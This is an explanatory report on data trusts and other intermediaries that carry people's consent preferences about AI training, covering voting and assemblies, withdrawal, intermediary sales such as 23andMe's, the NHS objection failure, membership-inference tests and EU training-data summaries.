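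*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* found a similar pattern in a 2021 survey of 45 people who ran or studied data trusts and comparable projects. Of the projects, 80% were less than five years old or not yet operating. That figure combines young projects that were already working with projects that had not started, so it doesn't show how many had real users. Although the respondents were enthusiasts to some degree, and Lawrence helped lead the project that commissioned the survey, they found the trustee's role difficult to put into practice. Most of their projects nevertheless performed four or five of the six functions that the commissioning group had listed for a data trust. Some had organised themselves as companies, foundations or cooperatives. A project can pool data and set rules for access without having the trustee whose loyalty was supposed to distinguish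 it from other intermediaries.

Some institutions called data trustees are operating. Lassak and colleagues mention Germany's cancer registry, which gives researchers anonymised data or lets them work with it in a controlled environment. It shows that an intermediary can restrict access when it holds the data. But a statute sets the registry's terms, and patients don't appoint its trustees. *Datentreuhänder als Schlüssel zum Datenteilen* (Technopolis, 2025) examines trustee projects that Germany's research ministry has funded in research and industry. It defines trustees as neutral intermediaries between those who supply data and those who use it, so they wouldn't necessarily take Ruth's side.

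The pilots offer almost no evidence on whether data trusts represent people faithfully. None appears to have published how many refusals its trustees sent to data users and how many of those the users obeyed. Without those counts, which a focus group or a design can't provide, nobody can calculate a failure rate. A trust would also need a fairly long record to show that failures are rare. If it passed on 100 refusals and users obeyed them all, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a trust with that rate would have a perfect run of 100 about one time in 20.

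A client considering a data trust should therefore ask for its trust deed and the record of a request the trustees turned down. The deed sets out what the trustees hold and whether a member can overrule them. The record should name the company that asked and show what happened to the data afterwards. If the trustees have never refused anyone, the client should find out whether they have received any requests. A trust that has approved all of its first 50 requests may have received only good ones, but it hasn't yet shown that its trustees will refuse a bad one.

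## Check how members decide and how they leave

Trustees who owe loyalty to every member need a rule for reaching a decision when members want different things. Suppose a trust looks after medical scans from 1,000 people. Of these people, 250 would accept any AI training; 600, including Ruth, would accept only non-commercial training; and 150, including her sister, want none.

If the members vote on each use, non-commercial training passes by 850 to 150 and commercial training fails by 750 to 250. Ruth gets what she wants, but researchers train on her sister's scans even though her sister refused. The trust could instead offer two licences, a non-commercial one covering 850 people's scans and a commercial one covering 250. That would honour everyone's answer, but the 250 would have to bargain with companies without the other members, and companies can more easily do without a small group.

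Existing services differ in who decides how data is used. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* gives the examples of Bitsabout.me, where people decide about each use of their data; Salus.coop, where a community decides together; and Jumbo, where people delegate the decisions. Researchers have also proposed randomly chosen assemblies and software that predicts each person's answer.

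| Way of deciding | Ruth's sister, who refuses | The 250 who accept commercial training |
|---|---|---|
| Individual settings | Her scans stay out | They can license their scans, but bargain as a small group |
| Member vote | Loses by 850 to 150 | Lose by 750 to 250 |
| Elected trustees | Probably loses, but one trustee may share her view | Probably lose, with one trustee on their side |
| Randomly chosen assembly | Probably loses, unless she can opt out | Probably lose |
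| Prediction software | Depends on a guess about her | Depends on a guess about each of them |

### Votes and elected trustees

The wording of a ballot can change its result. If the trust asks only whether to allow AI training, 850 members might vote yes. Trustees who took this as permission for commercial training would be acting against the wishes of 750 members.

Turnout can also change the result. Bunting and Lansdell warn that in a diverse group, the participants with the most power, the strongest incentive or the best information are likely to dominate a majority vote. If the prospect of payment leads all 250 supporters of commercial training to vote, but only one in five of the other 750 members, commercial training wins by 250 votes to 150.

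A trust can protect minorities by counting some groups' votes separately. Bunting and Lansdell describe TeX, a contract club set up by a savings industry association. Changing a TeX rule requires a majority in each group of members the change affects. A medical trust could give patients with a rare disease their own vote, so that other members couldn't license these patients' scans over the group's objections. This wouldn't help Ruth's sister, because people who refuse AI training aren't a group with its own vote. Each extra vote also makes it harder for a growing trust to respond to new uses and risks.

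Electing trustees saves members from voting on every request. With five seats shared in proportion to support, the 600 would get three trustees and the other two groups one each. Ruth's sister would then have someone to argue for her, but that trustee would still lose four to one on non-commercial training. If a simple majority decided each seat, the 600 could choose all five trustees.

A better arrangement lets each member decide which uses to allow, while the members or their trustees settle the terms together. The 850 could then negotiate jointly over security, audits and what happens to the results, while the sister's scans stayed out. But this works only if the trust can separate one member's data from another's, which it couldn't do with a choir's recording. Even with separate data, Ruth's scans could reveal something about her sister.

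### Randomly chosen assemblies

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose but have not tested "consent assemblies" that would decide for large populations. Organisers would invite people at random and pick a panel that resembles the affected population. Comparable citizens' panels usually have 30 to 200 members. The panel would question companies and independent experts, then accept a use, reject it or attach conditions. Organisers would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of the panel supported.

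In one of the researchers' two invented cases, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for images their users have uploaded. The panel includes people who have never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's pictures. It rejects the offer, partly because users couldn't have foreseen generative AI when they first consented. The researchers made up the outcome too, so it isn't evidence of how a real panel would decide. But including non-users is an advantage over a vote among members, because it would give a say to someone like Ruth, whose sister has posted a photo of her.

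A panel of 100 that exactly matched the 1,000 members would start with 85 people in favour of non-commercial training, well above the 75% threshold. A panel of 30 drawn at random would start below the threshold about 7% of the time. Selecting members partly by their attitudes to privacy, as Kyi and colleagues suggest, would reduce this risk. The discussion may then change people's minds. That could lead to a better decision, but it also means that a panel's yes is not a record of what Ruth herself wants.

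Kyi and colleagues concede that collective decisions reduce individual choice and may not be specific enough for the GDPR. They would therefore let people opt out, and they suggest that an assembly could recommend a default for individuals to accept or change. Most people would probably keep the default, as most shops keep their platform's setting, but it would at least come from people who had studied the question and had no commercial interest in the answer.

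Companies might try to influence a panel, so the researchers want a neutral body to run it. A company could also bring a revised proposal to a new panel after each rejection. If each panel had a 10% chance of agreeing, five attempts would produce at least one yes about 41% of the time. The rules should limit how soon a company can try again.

### Software that predicts the answer

Software could spare Ruth most of the questions by predicting her answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this with about 200 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which of their data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. The researchers then gave a language model each person's earlier answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

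The system was right on 85.1% of the 7,563 test decisions in which someone had chosen either always to share or never to share. It wrongly approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Without any of a person's earlier answers, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. This is slightly lower than the accuracy of approving every request, since people had allowed 69% of them, though that approach would have overridden every refusal.

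When the system predicted only the answers it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. But it covered only 25.9% of requests, so people would still have had to answer about three-quarters themselves.

The same error rates would make a larger share of the software's yeses wrong among people who mostly refuse. Of the 1,000 members, 750 reject commercial training. The software would mistakenly say yes for 15.2% of them, or 114 people, and correctly say yes for 213 of the 250 who accept. About 35% of its yeses would be wrong, compared with 7% in the study. The error rates for AI training could be higher or lower, because the study's participants were sharing data to get a task done, while Ruth may get nothing in return for her scans.

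Accuracy also depended on the type of data and the person. The system predicted every answer about hobbies correctly, but only 59.1% of those about payment details. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time. Ruth, who would share her health records with researchers but refuses to share her photos, may be similarly hard to predict.

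Newer language models may do better than the one in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini, but they would still learn from choices people made by mistake. Participants who wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data agreed to share it 78% of the time.

Wrong answers don't all cost the same. If the software wrongly says no, a study goes without Ruth's scans until she corrects the answer, which matters most if her disease is rare or the study is about to end. If it wrongly says yes, a developer may have finished training before she notices. Suppose a wrong yes does nine times as much harm as a wrong no, and p is the probability that Ruth would agree. Saying yes is then worthwhile only if

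p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9,

which means p must be above 90%. Wu and colleagues set part of their system to make both kinds of error equally common, which would be a poor choice here.

A predicted yes also isn't the clear affirmative act that the GDPR requires for consent. An intermediary could let software refuse on Ruth's behalf, but should ask her before agreeing to anything. Even then, as Kyi and colleagues point out, the software needs a lot of information about people to predict their privacy preferences, and people can't see what it has inferred.

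### What a withdrawal can undo

If Ruth leaves the trust, she may want further use of her scans stopped, the copies deleted, and the scans' influence removed from models already trained on them. An intermediary that promises "withdrawal" should say which of these it means.

An intermediary can already stop future use of the scans if it can reach every recipient, which cookie banners often fail to do. Each recipient also needs to keep a suppression list, as California's data brokers do, to catch copies that arrive later.

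A company that receives a withdrawal may still have time to use the data before it must delete it. Permission Slip is an American app that sends privacy requests to companies for its users. According to the app's FAQ, companies in most states have 45 days to comply and can often extend this to 90. A developer that receives Ruth's withdrawal in March could start training on her scans in April and delete them in May without missing the deadline. The trust's contract should therefore require recipients to stop using the scans as soon as they receive the withdrawal, even if deletion takes longer.

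Deletion is also feasible if the recipient can find every copy, including backups, edited versions and copies in datasets it has passed to others. The trust should get confirmation from each recipient, since deleting the scans from its own servers doesn't delete the recipients' copies.

Removing the influence of the scans from a trained model is much harder. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without them, which few developers would do for one person. Even this can fail if another copy of the scans remains in the dataset or if the new model learns from the old one's output. Faster techniques, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing model, but an outsider can't easily confirm that they worked. A filter that stops a model from reproducing the scans only hides their influence. A developer that has published the model for download also can't change the copies other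 people have. A trust can more realistically negotiate a date by which the developer must retire any model it trained on withdrawn data.

Some trusts may also make it hard to leave. Bunting and Lansdell collected several conditions a trust could set where one departure would disrupt other members or users. It could require a valid reason or the agreement of a majority of the other members, send the dispute to an arbitrator, or stop people who leave from rejoining for a time. These conditions may suit a retailer that supplies sales figures, but they would be unacceptable for Ruth's health records, at least where the trust relies on consent under the GDPR, which requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

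### When the intermediary is sold or closes

An intermediary may also shut down or be sold while people are still members. The genetic testing company 23andMe is a similar case, although it wasn't an intermediary for AI training. It held customers' DNA data along with their consents to research. When it went bankrupt in March 2025, it had more than 15 million customers. About 80% of them had agreed to research, according to OPB (2025), so a buyer stood to take over roughly 12 million research consents.

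23andMe at first planned to sell without a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reports to the bankruptcy court. This position had some legal basis, according to the law firm White and Williams, because US law requires such a report only for certain sales. The case got an ombudsman anyway, Neil Richards. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reports that he could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policy. He recommended getting "separate, affirmative consent" from customers first. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah argued that selling without that consent would break their genetic privacy laws, according to MedTech Dive.

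Another law firm, Loeb & Loeb (2025), disagreed with part of the ombudsman's reasoning. It argued that a new company could take 23andMe's place without breaking promises like the one not to share genetic data with employers or insurers unless customers gave explicit consent. That is a reasonable reading of the words, but people who trusted 23andMe with their DNA may not have meant to trust whoever bought it.

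On 27 June 2025 the judge rejected most of the objections and approved the sale to TTAM Research Institute for $305 million. 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up TTAM, a non-profit, the month before. The price comes to about $20 per customer, though it also covered the rest of the business. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data or opt out of research. Customers were to get an email at least two business days before the sale closed, according to Global News, but the sale still included the data of anyone who missed it or didn't respond.

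Asking everyone for consent could have been expensive for 23andMe's creditors. If a third of the customers had said yes and the rest had ignored the email, the buyer would have received data on about 5 million people instead of 15 million. Other bankrupt companies will have the same reason not to ask, and their customers may not get a buyer whose founder had run the company for years, as 23andMe's did. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, expect more sales of genetic data and find that existing laws don't fully protect it.

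Permission Slip is a closer comparison because it is an intermediary. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, launched it in 2022 and used it to process nearly 5 million requests. In May 2026, Consumer Reports announced in *Permission Slip's Next Chapter with DeleteMe* that it was transferring the app to DeleteMe, a company that removes people's information from the internet, and promised a "seamless" transition. DeleteMe (2026) has since confirmed the purchase. Consumer Reports' announcement doesn't mention letting users export their requests or choose again, although each of them had signed an agreement authorising the app to act for them.

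An automatic handover has advantages for Permission Slip's users, who want companies to delete their data or stop selling it, because a gap in service would have left those requests unfinished. A sale should therefore carry refusals over automatically but let permissions lapse unless the member confirms them. 23andMe's sale carried over permissions as well as refusals.

Member ownership should make a sale against members' wishes less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that an intermediary will survive. Driver's Seat, founded in 2019, was a cooperative owned by ride-hail and delivery drivers. Its app collected their work data and used it to show them how to earn more. The cooperative also planned to sell data to local and state governments, according to the DRK Foundation, which supports social enterprises.

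The Platform Co-op Directory lists the Driver's Seat cooperative at the stage of "Reflection and introspection" and gives its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry, dated March 2024, describes the cooperative's achievements largely in the past tense, but it doesn't record a closure or what happened to the drivers' data or their choices. Driver's Seat may have closed, paused or changed direction. A driver who had shared years of trips would need to know which, and who now holds the records.

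### Terms to look for

Bunting and Lansdell recommend that a trust's founding documents set out when it will close, who decides, and what happens to the data and the services that depend on it. The documents should also cover a sale. Members need time to act before a sale, and two business days is far too short if recipients can take 45 or 90 days to delete data.

| Term | What it should provide | Warning sign |
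|---|---|---|
| Export of preferences | Each choice, with its date and who set it, in a format another intermediary can load | Members have to copy their choices by hand |
| Notice before a sale or closure | Enough time to leave and get confirmation of deletion, such as 90 days | A few days, or notice only "where practicable" |
| A successor with the same duties | The buyer can't weaken the duties or extend the permitted uses without fresh consent | The buyer promises only to follow a privacy policy that it can rewrite |
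| A closure plan | A named body to take over the refusals, and money set aside to notify members and recipients | No plan, or a plan that relies on future income |

Ruth can test the export before she joins by asking for a sample file and checking whether another service can read it. The successor's duties are harder to test, because a bankruptcy court may not hold a buyer to the promises in the intermediary's terms. 23andMe, for example, asked to sell its assets free of its earlier liabilities. An intermediary that stores only Ruth's preferences and leaves her scans at the hospital may protect her better than such promises, because its creditors would have no scans to sell.

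## Test the whole chain

A regulator, an auditor or the intermediary itself can measure how many preferences reach developers by tracing a sample from the people who hold them to the companies that use their data. The intermediary's terms don't show this, even if they are good.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a preference about AI training. The intermediary captures 80% of these preferences correctly, stores 95% of those it captured and delivers 90% of those it stored, and the recipients obey 70% of those they receive. These numbers are invented, and each rate applies only to preferences that survived the step before. The share that arrives intact is

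0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.479,

or about 48%.

| Link | Success rate | Preferences lost, out of 1,000 | Share intact if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 80% | 200 | 60% |
| Recording | 95% | 40 | 50% |
| Transmission | 90% | 76 | 53% |
| Obedience | 70% | 205 | 68% |

Capture and obedience lose almost the same number of preferences, but fixing obedience would help far more. If recipients obeyed every preference that reached them, all 205 that they now ignore would be honored. Perfect capture would record 200 more preferences, but later links would lose about 80 of them. Capture may still be the better place to start, because an intermediary can reword its own question more easily than it can make a developer comply.

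The example also shows how a partial test can mislead. An intermediary that checked only its own database and messages would correctly find that about 86% of preferences (0.95 × 0.90) came through those two steps, even though fewer than half of the 1,000 people got what they wanted.

### Running the test

The tester starts by asking a random sample of members what they want, without showing them their stored answers, and compares their responses with the record. The sample has to include people who never touched a setting, since their stored answer may be the platform's default. If 80% of 400 responses match the record, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Some mismatches will come from people who have changed their minds, so the tester should ask about that too. Someone other than the intermediary should ask the questions, particularly if the intermediary earns more when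 people agree to AI use of their data.

Next, the tester enters new preferences and traces them to the recipients. Volunteers can let the tester use their names and some of their data, so that recipients can't recognise the tests and treat them with special care. The tests should include permissions as well as refusals, because a broken system that records everybody as refusing would pass any test that used only refusals. They should also include difficult cases, such as a cropped copy of Ruth's photo at an address she never registered.

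The tester then changes each preference and times the update at every recipient. Many of the tests should cover this step, because cookie audits found more false records after withdrawals than after first refusals. A useful benchmark is England's health service, where some opt-outs could take about seven weeks to apply. According to NHS Digital's *How opt outs work*, the agency collected these from doctors' surgeries once a month and could then take another 21 days to apply them. The slowest recipient matters more than the average. If nine developers update in two days and one takes 60, the average is under eight days, but the slowest developer has had two months to start a training run.

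Finally, the intermediary publishes how many tests it ran and, for each failure, which link failed, which recipient was involved and how many real people the same fault affected. It should announce the number of tests beforehand. Otherwise it could keep running small batches of tests until one had no failures and publish only that batch.

### How many tests are enough

If a share p of all cases fails, the chance that n random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of error-free tests needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p:

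n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 10% the answer, rounded up, is 29 tests, and for p = 1% it is 299. To support the same claim with one failure, the tester needs 46 tests for 10% and 473 for 1%, including the one that failed. The tester has to choose the larger sample in advance rather than add tests after seeing the failure.

An intermediary could defeat the rule by repeating the test until it passes. If the true failure rate is 10%, a batch of 29 will have no failures about 5% of the time, so one that ran 15 batches would have a better than even chance of getting at least one clean result to show its clients.

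The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and the tester draws them at random from all the cases that matter. Software tests often don't meet these conditions. If a tester enters 299 refusals through the same web form in the same week, they all pass through the same code, so they will probably all succeed or all fail. The tester also learns nothing about refusals that arrive through the phone app. To find faults that affect only some paths, the tester needs to test every path at least once. Three ways of entering a preference, four types of instruction and ten recipients make 120 paths, and a software update can break any of them the day after the test.

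### The 150,000 objections that never arrived

One such fault went unnoticed in England for about three years. Patients could tell their GP that they didn't want NHS Digital to share their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care. The GP recorded this "type 2 objection", and the surgery's software was supposed to send it to NHS Digital.

The health minister Jackie Doyle-Price (2018) disclosed in a written statement to Parliament that 150,000 objections had never reached NHS Digital. Patients had registered them between March 2015 and June 2018 at surgeries that used software from the company TPP. NHS Digital blamed a coding error by TPP, which apologised. NHS Digital had begun applying objections in April 2016, so for more than two years it released these patients' data for research and clinical audits against their wishes.

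Most of the chain worked. The patients had made a deliberate choice and their doctors had recorded it, but NHS Digital never received the objections, so it could not apply them.

| Test | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|
| Ask patients what they want and compare it with the surgery's record | No, the surgery had the right answer |
| Compare the surgery's record with NHS Digital's list | Yes |
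| Check whether NHS Digital released data on anyone on its list | No, the missing patients weren't on it |
| Enter a new objection at a TPP surgery and time its arrival | Yes, it would never have arrived |

The Register's *'Coding' cockup blamed for NHS cough-up of confidential info against patients' wishes* (2018) reports that about 10% of objections were lost. A tester who traced 29 objections drawn at random from the whole country would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was lost. But if the tester had traced 299 objections from surgeries that didn't use TPP's software, all of them would have arrived, and the tester would have wrongly concluded that the system was almost perfect. One test patient at a TPP surgery would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

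Official scrutiny didn't find the fault either. The UK regulator, the ICO, had reviewed NHS Digital's handling of these objections in 2016, after the agency failed to honour about 700,000 of them. According to The Register, NHS Digital avoided a penalty by promising a new system. That system could apply the objections it received, but evidently nobody compared them with the ones doctors had recorded. The ICO made further enquiries in 2018, and the National Data Guardian (2018), an official who speaks for patients on confidentiality, discussed the failure with her advisory panel. NHS Digital's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018-19* lists the failure as a significant internal control issue and says "we should have spotted the issue earlier".

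A receipt sent to each patient might have exposed the fault without any formal test. In June 2018 NHS Digital wrote to the people whose objections it held to say it was moving them to a new system. In *150,000 patients’ opt-outs not honoured; their confidential information sold for 3 years* (2018), the campaign group medConfidential advised anyone who had opted out since March 2015 and received no letter to check their status online. Phil Booth, its coordinator, told The Register that any patient concerned enough to opt out would have spotted the error "in an instant" if patients could see how their data was used. That is optimistic, since few people notice a missing letter, but it would have taken only a few of the 150,000 to expose the fault.

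The replacement lets patients register their choice directly with NHS Digital, which removes the link that failed. It also made registering a choice harder for some families. According to medConfidential, parents who wanted to opt out a young child had to post a seven-page form and four identity documents, when previously they could ask their doctor. A tester who checked only whether objections arrived would miss the people who gave up before submitting one.

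NHS Digital could eventually compare two lists, and it promised to contact the organisations that had received the data and get them to destroy it "where possible". An AI registry can compare its own list with what it sent, but it can't see which data a developer trained on.

### Detecting training data from outside

Researchers have tried to tell from a finished language model whether a particular text was in its training data, a task called membership inference. They use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, because training on a text usually makes the words in that text slightly more probable.

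In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this with OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and recipe. They randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added the chosen documents to the data while repeating one stage of the model's training. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's own version, which was trained on otherwise identical data.

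The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85% of the pairs, the inserted document became more probable relative to its partner. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the used ones. If an artists' group checked 100,000 documents, of which a developer had used 200, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 998, so more than 99% of the accusations would be false. An outsider would do worse, because nobody outside the developer has an identical model trained without the documents in question. Without a comparison model, none of the methods caught more than 1.6% of used documents at the same threshold.

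Detection was also weak in other recent work. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text used in training above a random unused one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best methods averaged 0.68. When the used and unused texts differed in other ways, such as their date, scores changed by up to 0.42. Earlier methods may have looked successful because they detected such differences instead of training.

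Some texts are easier to detect. With an ideal comparison model and a threshold set for that type of text, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, which Ruth's forum posts might resemble. They also detected 79% of scientific papers that they had inserted eight times, though they tested only about 100 pairs. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) therefore treats training on a text as a matter of dose rather than a yes or no. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller collection, can leave stronger traces. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski detected 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 1% false alarms. All of these tests used text, so the rates don't apply to Ruth's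 photos.

Whole collections are much easier to detect in a model's training data than single documents, so an intermediary could create a collection to test developers. It could write pairs of similar new texts and toss a coin to decide which text in each pair to publish with a refusal and which to keep private. If the published texts were consistently more probable under a developer's next model, the developer had probably trained on them. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs would be enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. If only an earlier published version of the model were available for comparison, the test would need 87 pairs.

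The test needs matched private texts because, without them, an intermediary could accuse a developer of using its members' work when the developer had only used similar work by other people. After the researchers inserted thousands of scientific papers into the training data, the model also assigned higher probabilities to papers it had never seen, and this shift was larger than the effect of inserting a paper itself. The intermediary should also publish some texts that permit AI use, because finding no sign of members' work doesn't show that a developer respected their preferences if the developer's crawler never visited the site. The developer has to provide the model's word probabilities, which it may refuse to do.

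### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template, partly to help people enforce their rights. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the duty began in August 2025 and enforcement a year later, but models already on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

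Few developers published summaries quickly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five documents to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), including one from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as a summary. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the same research group in Dublin, has since listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. Large developers mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. A high grade doesn't show that a developer obeyed refusals, because the researchers assess the document's quality, not whether it is true.

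The omissions matter most to someone like Ruth. The template asks for the most relevant domain names that a developer's crawlers visited. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed the summaries available in August and found that no provider had named specific websites. Most providers that used Common Crawl also didn't give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

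OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. It gives the amount of data in broad bands, such as more than a billion images. It answers the question about domain names with categories, including "community and general-interest sites". Ruth's gardening forum could belong to that category, but she can't tell whether OpenAI used it. The only opt-out signal OpenAI names for web data is robots.txt, which Ruth doesn't control on the forum or the social network.

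Developers can fairly defend leaving out individual pages, because the law requires a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed. That doesn't justify leaving out the domain names that the template calls for. Even with a perfect summary, Ruth couldn't tell whether a particular photo was in the data. The European Commission can check whether a summary complies and order corrections, but WilmerHale notes that the Commission won't audit the training content.

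### Testing with access to the records

Someone with access to the training data can search for a text instead of guessing from probabilities. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes (about 9 terabytes) of OLMo 2's training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents, and removed 156 documents that overlapped. They could have missed paraphrases and shorter passages, but they got an answer about each document, which their statistical tests could rarely provide.

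An auditor could do the same for a registry. The developer would need to list every file in each training run, with its source, download date, content fingerprint and registry check result. The auditor would search this list and the data itself for a random sample of refused works and for the test preferences that the intermediary had planted. Under California's proposed audits of data brokers, auditors would rely on logs and samples of records rather than managers' assurances. Where developers can't let outsiders see personal or licensed data, the auditor could run the search on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

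A developer could still leave a dataset off its list. The auditor can check for this by comparing the amount of data on the list with the amount that the training software logged. The planted texts provide a second check. If the model has clearly learned from planted texts that aren't on the list, the developer must have trained it on undeclared data.
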